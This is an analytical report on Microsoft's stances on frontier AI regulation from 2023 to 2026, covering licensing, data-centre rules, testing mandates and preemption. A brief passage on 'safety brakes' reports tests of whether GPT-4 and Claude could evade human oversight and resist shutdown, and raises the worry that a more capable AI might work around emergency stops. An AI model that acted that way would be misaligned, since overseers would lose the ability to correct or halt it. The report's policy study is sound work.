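# Microsoft's public positions on frontier AI regulation, 2023 to 2026

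## Microsoft's place in frontier AI and the rules in dispute

Microsoft is an American technology company that sells software, cloud computing and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. In May 2023 it asked the US government to license the most capable AI models, which would require a regulator's permission before anyone could develop or deploy one. Since then it has taken positions on federal law, state bills, an attempt in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. On 8 December 2026 its president, Brad Smith, called for a US law requiring safety testing of the most advanced models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

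That record could show a steady position, a retreat from the 2023 proposal, or a company following its commercial interest. Much of the disagreement depends on distinctions that are easy to blur, such as the one between having to test a model and needing permission to release it.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. (Microsoft's 2023 papers use the phrase "highly capable model".) A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now, so a lawmaker who wants to regulate the frontier has to choose a criterion, such as the computing power used in training, the developer's revenue, or the model's results on tests of dangerous abilities. The choice of criterion determines which companies the rule covers.

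### Microsoft's three roles

In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), the policy paper behind Smith's December call, Microsoft distinguishes compute providers, model developers, platform operators, application developers and deployers because, it says, each sees different risks and controls different safeguards. Microsoft fills all five roles. Three of its businesses matter most for frontier rules.

Microsoft rents out computing power. Training a frontier model takes very many specialised chips, and many developers rent them from a cloud provider instead of buying their own. Microsoft (2026) announced with its fourth-quarter results that revenue from Azure, its cloud service, passed $100 billion for the first time in the fiscal year to 30 June 2026. Over that year, the servers, network equipment and software on Microsoft's books grew from $132.8 billion to $215.9 billion at cost, according to its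 *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report to the US securities regulator. The rule that bears most directly on this business is a "know your customer" (KYC) duty, an idea from banking, which would require cloud providers to verify who is renting the chips, whether or not they train models themselves.

Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and sells OpenAI's models. It paid $13 billion for its stake (Edwards, 2025, *AI won’t become a bubble as long as everyone stays ‘thoughtful’*). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft (2025) valued the holding at about $135 billion, or roughly 27 percent of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. The two companies loosened the arrangement in April 2026. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell through any cloud (Microsoft,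 2026, *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. Microsoft kept its 27 percent stake, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of its total and more than it received from Xbox, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* from the company's quarterly filing. A rule that delayed an OpenAI release would therefore affect Microsoft even if it didn't name Microsoft, because Microsoft owns shares in OpenAI, receives revenue from it, and sells its products. Microsoft also has a smaller investment in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models and one of OpenAI's main rivals. Its results for the quarter to June 2026 included a $3.2 billion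 gain on that investment.

Developer is the newest of the three roles. In May 2023 Microsoft had no frontier model of its own and relied on OpenAI's. The October 2025 agreement left it free to pursue artificial general intelligence (roughly, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) alone or with other partners. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the company was replacing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with its own "MAI" models in some app features. In an interview in *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026), Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team, described self-sufficiency as its long-term mission.

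How close this has brought Microsoft to the frontier depends on the measure. In October 2026 it announced MAI-Base-2, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 80 billion are active at a time. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told staff that it outperformed the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and took a quarter of the computing power to train, according to *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report citing Business Insider. That comparison covers only pre-training, the first stage of building a model, and OpenAI's newer models are more capable. In November, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reported that the company's coding model reached 98 percent of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40 percent of the price, and that its cybersecurity model beat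 the larger GPT-6 Astra on one security benchmark at under 2 percent of the cost per task. A rule that applied only to the most capable general models might therefore miss Microsoft's own, though one triggered by hacking ability might cover them.

### Who speaks for the company

Four people make most of Microsoft's statements about AI policy. Smith's are the most authoritative. He joined in 1993, once ran the company's European legal group from Paris, served as general counsel from 2001 to 2015, and has been vice chair and president since September 2021. He is the only one of the four among the six executive officers listed in Microsoft's annual report, and readers can safely treat his requests to legislatures as company policy.

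Natasha Crampton is Chief Responsible AI Officer. Her work covers the company's internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, and the central review that Microsoft's products go through before release. Microsoft recently rewrote the standard to separate the duties of AI developers from those of deployers, and to set different requirements for models, platform services and applications. Fred Humphries has headed US government affairs, the team that lobbies on particular bills.

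Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, joined Microsoft in early 2024 and runs Microsoft AI, which builds the MAI models. He speaks as a developer, often about long-term danger, so an interview with him is weaker evidence of what the company's lobbyists want than a letter from Humphries would be. In December 2026, though, he and Smith spoke together. Giella (2026) reported in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* that Suleyman said the US government needs to define the "safe frontier" of AI development.

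Microsoft also speaks through trade associations, which lobby on behalf of their member companies. An association can send a letter opposing a bill without disclosing which members asked for the letter, which went along and which objected in private. Microsoft's dues help pay for such letters, but that doesn't show that Microsoft wrote them or agreed with every line. A company that wants to resist a bill quietly may find that ambiguity useful.

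### From promises to licences

Proposals for governing frontier models differ mostly in how much of the decision to release a model they leave to its developer.

Voluntary commitments are the least binding. In December 2025 Suleyman pledged that Microsoft would stop developing any system that might "run away from us" (Bloomberg Law, *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025). Microsoft itself judges whether a system has reached that point, and such a promise gives a regulator little to enforce. Some voluntary instruments carry more legal weight. For instance, a company need not sign the EU Code of Practice, but signing is a way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, which is binding.

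A published safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a developer tests for, the results it would consider alarming, and what it would do in response. A law can require developers to publish a framework and can penalise a company that doesn't follow its own. But each company writes its own framework, so a developer with a lax one can comply by following it.

Incident reporting obliges a company to tell the authorities when something has gone wrong. A company that fears punishment for every near miss will report fewer of them. In its December 2026 paper, Microsoft separates mandatory reports of defined critical incidents from protected sharing of vulnerabilities, near misses and warning signs. Reporting helps a government learn, but it comes too late to prevent the incident being reported.

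Mandatory testing moves scrutiny to before release. The term covers testing by the developer, an outside firm, or a government body, which are very different rules. Microsoft's 2026 paper combines all three, with outside scrutiny increasing with risk and government testing required for models at the "true frontier". Under a duty to test alone, the developer must find out what its model can do, and perhaps share the results, but may still release the model even if the results are bad.

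A power to halt a release closes that gap, because officials who dislike a model's test results can block its release or attach conditions. Constantin (2026) reported in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* that Microsoft's December plan would give US officials such a power by mid-2027.

The strictest rule is a licence, under which a company may not develop or deploy a model until a regulator approves it. Governments regulate aircraft and new medicines in roughly this way. Both a licence and a halt power let the government keep a model off the market, but they have different effects when the government does nothing. If an agency has three months to examine a model but is short of staff and doesn't finish, the company can start selling the model under a halt power but has to wait under a licence. A licence can also carry continuing conditions, and a regulator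 can revoke it if the holder breaks them.

The ladder ranks rules by legal power, which is only loosely related to how much they constrain developers. A licence that an agency grants to every applicant within a week would constrain developers less than a demanding test with a real chance of failure. The ladder also doesn't capture when a rule applies or who must comply with it. A developer can run a powerful model internally for months before selling it, and a rule that starts at release doesn't cover that use. KYC rules apply to whoever controls access to chips or models, so they can be combined with rules on any rung.

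### How federal and state law interact

In the United States, both Congress and the states can regulate AI. When their laws conflict, the Constitution makes valid federal law override state law, which is called preemption. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or courts can infer preemption when a company could not obey both laws or when federal rules are so thorough that they leave no room for the states. An executive order can preempt state law only if it rests on authority that Congress or the Constitution has already given the president.

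Where Congress has not acted, the states are largely free to do so. In early December 2026 Microsoft was still asking Congress to make government testing of frontier models mandatory, but states had already acted. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and then SB 53, which became law in 2025. New York passed the RAISE Act. All three target the developers of frontier models. Such laws have effects well beyond the states that pass them, since a developer that sells nationwide can hardly stay out of California, and keeping a separate model for each state would make little sense. Companies complain of a patchwork of differing duties. Supporters of state action answer that a patchwork is better than no regulation, and that Congress might not act for years.

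A federal law can set a floor, a national minimum that every developer must meet and that states may exceed. It can also set a ceiling, so that the national rule replaces state rules on the same subject. Or Congress can bar states from enforcing their laws and impose no federal duty in their place, as the moratorium proposed in 2025 would have done for a period of years. The call for "a single national standard", common in corporate statements, is therefore ambiguous. A company that makes it could want a strict federal licence in place of weaker state laws, or a light federal law in place of stricter ones. To tell which, one has to look at the federal duties the company asks for and whether it would accept preemption of state laws without them.

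### Timeline

- May 2023: *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*
- September 2023: Brad Smith's testimony to a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee
- 2024: California's SB 1047
- November 2024: *AI for Startups*, a joint statement by Microsoft and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz
- Spring and summer 2025: the moratorium proposal in Congress
- August 2025: the list of signatories to the EU Code of Practice
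- July 2026: Microsoft's annual report for fiscal 2026
- 8 December 2026: *AI Safety Can't Wait*

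## What Microsoft proposed in 2023

At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called for licensing of the most capable AI models (testimony and transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI*, 2023). Nine days later, Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023), a 42-page paper known as the Blueprint after its subtitle. In it, the company backed Altman's call, supported a new regulator to run the licensing, and described what a licensed developer would have to do.

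Google's policy paper, published a few days earlier, didn't go as far. Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune on the day of Microsoft's launch that Google wanted existing regulators to update their rules for AI, each in its own sector. Altman's enthusiasm for strict law also had limits. The day before the launch, he had told reporters in London that OpenAI would withdraw from Europe if it tried to comply with the EU's planned AI Act and couldn't.

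Licensing is only one of the Blueprint's five points. In the other four, Microsoft asked governments to build on a voluntary AI risk management guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to require emergency controls on AI that runs critical infrastructure, to give academics access to computing power, and to form partnerships with companies. The second half of the paper describes Microsoft's internal rules. The Blueprint addressed the United States, and Microsoft later wrote versions of the proposals for Europe.

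### Rules for applications, models and data centres

Microsoft wanted regulation to follow the way companies build AI. It described a stack of technologies, with applications such as ChatGPT at the top, models such as GPT-4 in the middle and data centres at the bottom. Different companies may run different layers, and they control different things, so Microsoft proposed a different kind of rule for each layer.

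For AI applications, Microsoft mostly wanted governments to enforce existing laws. The ban on racial discrimination in mortgage lending, for example, already applies when a bank uses AI, and Microsoft saw no need for a new statute. It did want regulators to hire people who understand AI, such as experts at the Food and Drug Administration who could evaluate a company's use of AI in clinical trials.

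Microsoft wanted new laws for highly capable models because developers cannot fully predict what these models can do. Larger models had shown abilities that nobody had observed in smaller ones, and Microsoft admitted that developers had sometimes found the limits of a model's abilities only by releasing it to users in a controlled way. It wrote that American developers had so far held themselves to high safety standards, but that society shouldn't have to rely on their self-restraint and that other developers might be careless or malicious. This is a decent argument for licensing, but the unpredictability of these models also limits what licensing can achieve. If some abilities show up only in use, testers will miss them before release, however strict the regulator is. Microsoft's proposal for monitoring after release makes most sense as a response to this problem.

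Microsoft proposed a second licence for data centre operators. OpenAI developed GPT-4 on a supercomputer Microsoft had built for it in Iowa, with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips. A regulator can find a building like that far more easily than a copy of a model, and Microsoft called data centres "an effective control point". To get a licence, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly for compliance with export controls. Developers that built their own data centres could qualify, as well as large cloud companies.

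Microsoft expanded the banking idea of "know your customer" into three duties, which it called "KY3C". The developer of a powerful model would have to know its cloud, which in practice meant using a licensed data centre. The company dealing directly with a customer would have to know that customer, at least for sensitive uses. AI-generated video and audio would carry a label so that the public would know the content was AI-generated. Microsoft suggested, as one possible approach, that data-centre operators could report very large uses of computing power so that the regulator could investigate whether an unlicensed developer was training a model. It left open who should collect and keep the customer data.

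These duties would have applied to Microsoft's own cloud business. In *Governing AI*, his speech launching the paper in Washington, Smith acknowledged that the company fitted in "at every layer". With its resources, Microsoft could also bear the duties more easily than most companies. GeekWire pointed out the same day that few others could match Microsoft's nearly 350 staff working on AI governance.

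### Safety brakes

Microsoft also proposed rules for AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water systems and city traffic. It called these rules "safety brakes", after the elevator brake that Elisha Otis demonstrated in 1854.

The government would first decide which AI systems needed safety brakes. Microsoft suggested starting with systems that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, act at least partly on their own, and could do large-scale harm. An AI office assistant at a power company would not be covered. Developers would then have to design each covered system to detect unintended behaviour and switch itself off, and operators would have to test it regularly. The system could run only in a licensed data centre, whose operator would have a separate means of stopping it if the first brake failed.

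Microsoft itself raised the objection that an AI system more capable than people might work around the brakes. It replied that the Alignment Research Center, an independent group, had tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and had found that neither was capable enough. The finding was reassuring only about the models of early 2023. Microsoft seems to have accepted this, since it went on to say that governments needed to get ahead of future models, and gave this as a reason for special rules for frontier models.

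### Which models would need a licence

Microsoft wanted the government to license a small number of AI models and exempt the rest. That requires a threshold for deciding which models need a license, but the Blueprint doesn't give a numerical one.

The easiest thing to measure is training compute, the amount of computation a developer uses to train a model. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and a data-centre operator can see it being used. But Microsoft expected compute to become a worse guide to a model's abilities over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computation. Suppose a law sets a compute threshold that captures the frontier models of 2023. If a developer can later build an equally capable model with a quarter of the compute, that model may fall below the threshold although it is no less dangerous. Suleyman later described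 a saving of that size for Microsoft's MAI-Base-2.

Microsoft thought a threshold based on capabilities would be better in the long run. A model would need a licence if it was highly capable in areas that matter for safety and security, or if it represented a breakthrough that people needed to understand before going further. Nobody had yet worked out how to measure this, so Microsoft suggested that governments might begin with a compute threshold and commit to replacing it with a capability threshold "in short order".

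Compute and capability thresholds suit different kinds of licence, a problem Microsoft didn't discuss. If a developer needs a licence to train a model, the regulator has to know before training whether the model is covered. The regulator can judge this from the planned compute, but it can only predict the model's capabilities, and Microsoft had just explained that predictions about these models often fail. A capability threshold works much better for a licence to release a model, because by then testers can examine it.

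### The 2023 checklist

The Blueprint contains eight demands about frontier models that can serve as a measure of what Microsoft asked for later:

1. A licence to develop or deploy a highly capable model.
2. A new regulator to run the licensing regime.
3. Advance notice of large training runs.
4. Risk assessments that look for dangerous or breakthrough capabilities.
5. Extensive testing before release, by experts inside and outside the company.
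6. Controls on deployment that match the assessed risk, with monitoring afterwards.
7. Licensed data centres, with checks on customers.
8. A footing for cooperation between countries that share safety and security goals.

Microsoft endorsed the licence and the regulator outright, but it listed notice of training runs, risk assessments and testing as examples of requirements it envisioned, so a law that left one of them out wouldn't necessarily have gone against the proposal. International cooperation mattered because anyone with access to a model's weights (its parameters) could easily move them to another country, beyond the reach of any national licence.

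Microsoft also promised to share its technical knowledge to help governments set the threshold for licensing, to support their work on the conditions for a licence, and to support enforcement.

### One model's path through the regime

Microsoft's demands fit together roughly as a procedure, though the company didn't set them out that way. A hypothetical example is a start-up that plans to train a model more capable than GPT-4 and has no data centre of its own.

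The start-up estimates that its training run will exceed the compute threshold and notifies the regulator. If a licence to "develop" means what it appears to mean, the start-up also needs permission before it begins. It then rents chips from a licensed data centre, whose operator verifies the start-up's identity and may report the size of the run. The regulator can compare that report with its list of licensed developers.

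The start-up pauses training at several checkpoints to assess the model. If it discovers at one of them that the model is unexpectedly good at finding flaws in software, the Blueprint would require it to share this with the regulator in time for someone to act. The data-centre operator would have to protect the model from theft and exchange information about threats with the start-up and the regulator.

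After training, the start-up's own experts and outside specialists test the model. How widely the start-up can deploy it depends on the risk they find and on how well users, regulators and others could manage the remaining risk. Microsoft's chart of the proposed rules refers to licensing deployment for "permitted uses", so the regulator might allow a general chatbot but restrict the model's hacking abilities to security firms that had passed a customer check.

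The model then goes on sale from a licensed data centre. A bank that uses it to assess loan applications must obey lending law. A power company that wants it to control the grid must add safety brakes. The start-up keeps monitoring the model and, as Smith explained in his launch speech, tells the government about any problems.

The proposal is least clear about how much of this would happen before training. Microsoft repeatedly referred to a licence to develop or deploy, and in its chart it placed the licence for training with the data centre. In the speech, Smith said a developer would need a licence before deploying a model, and that the process had to move quickly to avoid slowing innovation. The timing matters because a regulator whose power began at deployment couldn't stop a developer from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

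### The September testimony

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee that had heard Altman, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, announced their own framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Smith testified about it four days later.

The framework is a five-paragraph outline, reproduced in *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. Companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and reporting of harmful incidents. The body could audit them, and its staff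 would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. People harmed by AI could sue.

The framework partly overlaps with Microsoft's checklist. It includes a licence, a regulator and testing before release, and its risk-management condition comes close to a risk assessment. It doesn't mention notice of training runs, licensed data centres or cooperation between regulators in different countries. It is also broader than the Blueprint in some ways, since it would license some high-risk uses of less capable models and expose companies to private lawsuits. Both include "safety brakes", but the framework's examples are a notice to people when AI makes decisions about them and a right to human review, while Microsoft's version was an emergency stop for a power grid.

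In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) called the framework "a strong and positive step" and said that Microsoft supported licensing under an independent oversight body. He also asked for international cooperation and for data-centre licences, which the framework lacked. Much of the testimony repeats the Blueprint, so the changes in wording are easy to see.

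| Demand | Blueprint, May 2023 | Written testimony, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | "we endorse that call" | "appropriate for Congress to consider" |
| Regulator | supports "a new regulator" | supports "an independent oversight body" |
| Notice of training runs | "we envision" | "may require" |
| Risk assessments | "we envision" | "may require" |
| Testing before release | "we envision" | "may need to undertake" |
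| Deployment controls | "will need to be controlled" | "may be required" |
| Monitoring after release | "will be essential" | "may also help" |
| Licensed data centres | "we see a role" | "we therefore see a role" |
| International cooperation | "must provide a footing" | "must provide a footing" |

Microsoft's language softened mainly on licence holders' obligations. The clearest change is on monitoring, which Microsoft first described as essential and later as possibly helpful. The change is smaller for notice of training, risk assessments and testing, because "we envision" was already tentative. Smith was also commenting on a framework that two senators had written, so "appropriate for Congress to consider" may be little more than a witness's courtesy. He still wrote that any licensing regime "must ensure" that highly capable models meet defined safety and security objectives.

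In his testimony, Smith also asked Congress to consider the importance of an innovative open-source ecosystem and how licensing would affect open-source models, a concern that hardly appears in the Blueprint. He was more specific about international cooperation. He wanted countries to recognise one another's evaluations, so that a system judged safe in one could qualify as safe in another, much as common standards let an aircraft fly from Brussels to New York without a refit. This would help regulators work together and spare companies like Microsoft repeated approvals.

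Smith supported licensing more firmly in person than in writing. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), he called it "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios", though not enough to deal with every problem. He said a developer of a frontier model would need a government licence before going forward, just as a driver needs one before taking a car on the road. The written "may" is hard to read as a retreat from licensing, because Smith told the senators this on the same day.

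Smith's answers to Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia are better evidence that Microsoft's proposal was narrower. Ossoff asked whether a company would need a licence to train a model, to sell access to it, or to use it. Smith replied that the answer might vary but that it should mostly be "a license to deploy". He thought developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. He compared the arrangement to aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration certifies a new Boeing aircraft before an airline can fly it. A future "GPT-12" would need the equivalent before release. Its developer would need a licence to offer the model to others, but Microsoft wouldn't need another one to put it into Office.

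So by September Microsoft had mostly replaced its proposed development licence with a duty to report development. It's unclear how much of a change this was, since Smith's launch speech in May had also described a licence for deployment. But the Blueprint's wording was broader, and a duty to report a training run gives a regulator less power than the right to refuse permission for it.

One of the two other witnesses, William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker NVIDIA, thought that governments could effectively regulate only the use and deployment of models, because developers could train them anywhere and carry them on a USB drive. The other, Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, regarded audits, assessments and certifications as necessary half measures. He wanted outright bans on some uses, such as emotion recognition, and asked whether certain systems should exist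 at all. Smith agreed that half measures weren't enough, but didn't take up the proposed bans.

Hawley pressed Smith to voluntarily raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot above 13. Smith agreed only to discuss it with colleagues. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith said he wasn't asking for trust and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. Blumenthal hoped for legislation by the end of 2023, but a year after the hearing AGORA still listed the framework as a proposal.

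### Gaps in the 2023 texts

Microsoft said in May that its ideas needed more work, and four months later several of the hardest questions were still unanswered, including which models the law should cover. When Ossoff asked whether it should apply to the most powerful models of the moment or to every model above a fixed level, Smith called this a critical question that people in industry, government and universities were still working on. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also argued that the senators would have to define key terms before anyone could license AI developers properly.

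Neither the Blueprint nor Smith's written testimony proposes a penalty for training or releasing a model without a licence, or gives the grounds on which a regulator could refuse one. Smith's comparison with aircraft implies that if outside experts found that the start-up's model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the regulator would keep it off the market until the developer had fixed the problem. The senators' outline, however, makes a licence depend on having a testing programme and doesn't say what happens if the model does badly in the tests. Microsoft had left governments to define the conditions, so one could read its proposal as a strict safety standard or as a list of procedures to complete. Neither text sets a deadline for the regulator, even though Smith wanted quick decisions.

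Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, posed a deeper problem. The Blueprint directly mentions open-source models only once, in a passage on academic research, as smaller models that were emerging and were "clearly" important. Microsoft also noted that many experts thought secrecy about model weights was essential for security, but it didn't say whether a licensed developer could publish them. Kahn saw at once that a developer that gives its model to everyone can hardly check its customers. He also mentioned a start-up, Together, that had proposed training large models on networks of idle computers, including people's laptops, which would avoid licensed data centres.

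In September, Smith described a problem with regulating small open-source models, but he had no solution. In the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee record, he asks the senators to picture an academic who builds an open-source model that does only four things well, using far fewer chips than GPT-4. If someone could use one of those abilities to create a virus that spread around the world, the model would need controls, even though a compute threshold might miss it. But if the law required a licence for every small model, only a few big companies might be able to get one. Smith called this a "conundrum". He said Microsoft was trying to build protections into its data centres so that open-source models could run there safely. Those protections do not cover copies running elsewhere.

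Neither text discusses state AI laws. Smith's written testimony mentions the governors of California, North Dakota and Virginia only to praise their use of AI in government. He told Ossoff that licensing would need "national regulation", but didn't say whether states could add their own rules. The senators' framework raised the possibility that state attorneys general could enforce the law alongside the new body. Blumenthal, a former attorney general like Hawley, spoke warmly of the idea at the hearing, but Smith's written testimony doesn't discuss it.

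In 2023, Microsoft came closest to expressing a view on state regulation in a story Smith told in the launch speech. He said that the framers of the US Constitution watched a steamboat demonstration in August 1787 and voted a week later to let Congress grant patents. Until then only the states could grant them, which he said had held back innovation. The story suggests that he preferred national rules for new technology, but it is weak evidence of a position on preemption. Microsoft could later ask Congress to override state laws without contradicting its 2023 texts, which proposed a licence as the national rule.

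## Three readings of Microsoft's record

Microsoft left so much open in 2023 that people can agree on what it did afterwards and still disagree about whether it kept to its proposal. On one reading, the licence was the main part of the proposal, so a later statement that leaves it out is a step back. On another, the main part was a single national regime for a few dangerous models, so Microsoft could change the legal tool and still be asking for the same thing. Others think Microsoft mainly wanted protection from competitors, and they would ask who pays for each rule.

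The consistency and retreat readings contradict each other, but the self-interest reading is compatible with either because it concerns Microsoft's motives. A company can follow its interests by keeping its positions or changing them, so evidence that Microsoft stood to gain from a position doesn't show that the company was inconsistent.

### Consistency

This reading is mainly Microsoft's own. In its December 2026 paper, the company presents its ideas as "building on the foundational priorities" of the 2023 Blueprint.

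There is a good case that Microsoft's position has been consistent. In the Blueprint, Microsoft said it wanted to regulate only a small number of very advanced models, not the "rich ecosystem" of existing ones. The 2026 paper again reserves the strictest testing for frontier models. Microsoft's tone has been steady too. In his September 2023 testimony, Smith praised the senators' licensing plan as "a sensible balance" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that common sense meant "don't be heavy-handed, but have enough of a touch" to do what is necessary.

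On this reading, Microsoft asked for different laws at different times because different laws were possible. In September 2023 a Democrat and a Republican were jointly proposing a licence. By the summer of 2026 the White House had ruled one out. Fortune reported that a June executive order set up a voluntary review of models before release and explicitly avoided a formal licensing system. A company that still wanted governments to examine frontier models could agree to voluntary testing, and Microsoft did. McCann (2026), in *The New Standard*, reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed in May to let the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute test their most advanced models before deployment, for risks to national security and large-scale risks to public safety. Seven months later Microsoft asked Congress to make government testing compulsory,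 a sequence consistent with one fixed aim.

Microsoft would also have had a practical reason to want a statute. Critics told Fortune that the administration had in effect built a licensing regime without legislation or clear rules. Officials had already shown, in a dispute with Anthropic, that they would use export controls when a company declined to cooperate voluntarily. Smith complained that the government lacked the tools it needed. A law would provide some of those tools and let developers know in advance what officials could do to them.

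The claim that "Microsoft pressed for what could pass" is hard to test because it can excuse almost any position. If Microsoft asks for little or nothing, unfavourable politics can always be the explanation. The claim could be tested by assuming that a company that still wanted a licence would occasionally mention it as a long-term aim, since that is easy to do, and would support a bill close to its own proposal, or at least not work against it. Microsoft's reference to "foundational priorities" gives the claim little support because it doesn't commit the company to the licence.

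### Retreat

The retreat reading is that Microsoft asked for strict rules when none were near, then went quiet or sided with opponents once legislators wrote actual bills. Paul Barrett, deputy director of the Center for Business and Human Rights at New York University's business school, made a similar prediction before there was any record to judge. He told Axios (2023), two months after Microsoft published the Blueprint, that he worried about how companies would respond to specific legislation. He expected them to say that every proposal was not quite right, as they had with bills on social media. Barrett was talking about the AI industry in general, so his prediction still has to be checked against Microsoft's conduct.

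A company might behave like this because calling for a law that no legislature is about to pass requires little of it and can bring real benefits, while an actual bill brings compliance costs, deadlines and perhaps lawsuits. Altman won praise for his openness to regulation at the Senate hearing, according to GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI's rewards and minimize its risks?*. Smith had shared Microsoft's proposals with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who was developing his own AI framework.

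This sort of retreat is easy because Microsoft's 2023 proposal named no threshold, penalty or ground for refusing a licence. Any legislator who writes a bill has to fill those gaps, and Microsoft can object to the details while still supporting the general idea. If a bill required outside testing of every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute and fined developers that skipped it, a company could say that it supports testing but that compute is a poor measure, the fine is too high and the wrong agency is in charge. Each of these criticisms might be fair, but Barrett worries about a company that finds one for every bill.

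A company can also abandon a position in good faith. Microsoft might have decided that a licence would be too slow for models that developers replace every few months, or that mandatory testing would achieve most of the same safety with less delay. One would then expect it to explain the change, as it had explained its case for licensing at length. If it dropped the demand without explanation, the less flattering reading is more likely. Its silence on a bill matters only when the bill covers the same ground as its own proposal, because a company of Microsoft's size says nothing about most bills.

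How far Microsoft retreated, if it did, also depends on how strict its original position was. Senator Hawley told Axios that the licensing he had in mind was closer to disclosure, with some required guardrails. He didn't want a "hugely onerous regime" that only major corporations could comply with. If Microsoft meant something equally mild, moving from licensing to mandatory testing would be a small change. Smith's comparison with aircraft certification suggests that he meant something stricter.

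### Self-interest and how capture works

Critics began to suspect Microsoft of seeking regulatory capture on the day it published the Blueprint. The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its classic form in 1971, when he argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026).

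A company can gain from regulation that costs it money if the regulation costs its competitors more. Suppose a licence costs every developer $10 million a year for tests, lawyers and security. Microsoft would hardly notice, but a start-up with sales of $50 million would spend a fifth of its revenue on it. If the start-up gives up, or its founders never start, Microsoft may keep customers worth far more than the $10 million.

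Part of the cost to Microsoft would have been for things it already did. In its paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) described its pre-release product safety reviews and a Responsible AI Council led by Smith and chief technology officer Kevin Scott. Most start-ups would have had to build something similar from nothing.

Licences for data centres could also help Microsoft by bringing it customers. A developer that couldn't get its own data centre licensed would have to rent from a company that could, and Microsoft is one of the largest such companies. In a submission to the European Commission's competition department about Microsoft and OpenAI, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2024) argued that smaller AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic might in time have threatened Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but were instead coming to depend on the giants for infrastructure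 and money. ICCL was criticising investments and partnerships and didn't discuss the Blueprint, but a law that sent more developers to licensed clouds could deepen the dependence it described.

Regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt" process, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Officials who have to regulate something they don't fully understand will ask the people who do, and in AI many of those people work for the companies being regulated. Frontier AI also meets three conditions that, according to *Law Proofing the Future*, make capture more likely: the technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

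In 2023 Microsoft offered to help governments set the licensing threshold. Few people outside Microsoft and OpenAI knew much about GPT-4, so a regulator would have been foolish to refuse the help, but the threshold decides which companies the law covers. In 2026 Microsoft asked governments to involve industry experts in implementing testing "from the start", while keeping authority over requirements and important decisions. Whether governments would keep that authority in practice depends on whether they have enough experts of their own to disagree with industry.

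Capture can also produce laws that are too weak. To study this possibility, Wei, Ezell and two co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a company developing general-purpose models. Their paper, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, reports that most of the experts were less concerned about the excessive regulation Stigler described than about weak rules or no rules. The experts' examples included exemptions for particular companies, reliance on self-regulation, and laws that move duties from model developers to the businesses that use the models. They mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss, more than any other channel of influence. It came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13.

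The theory of capture predicts two different kinds of lobbying. A company that wants to keep competitors out will ask for demanding rules with high fixed costs and resist exemptions for small or open-weight developers, while one that wants to save money will ask for high thresholds, voluntary promises or no law at all. A critic who uses whichever version fits can explain any position Microsoft takes, which makes the charge of self-interest as hard to test as the excuse that nothing better could pass.

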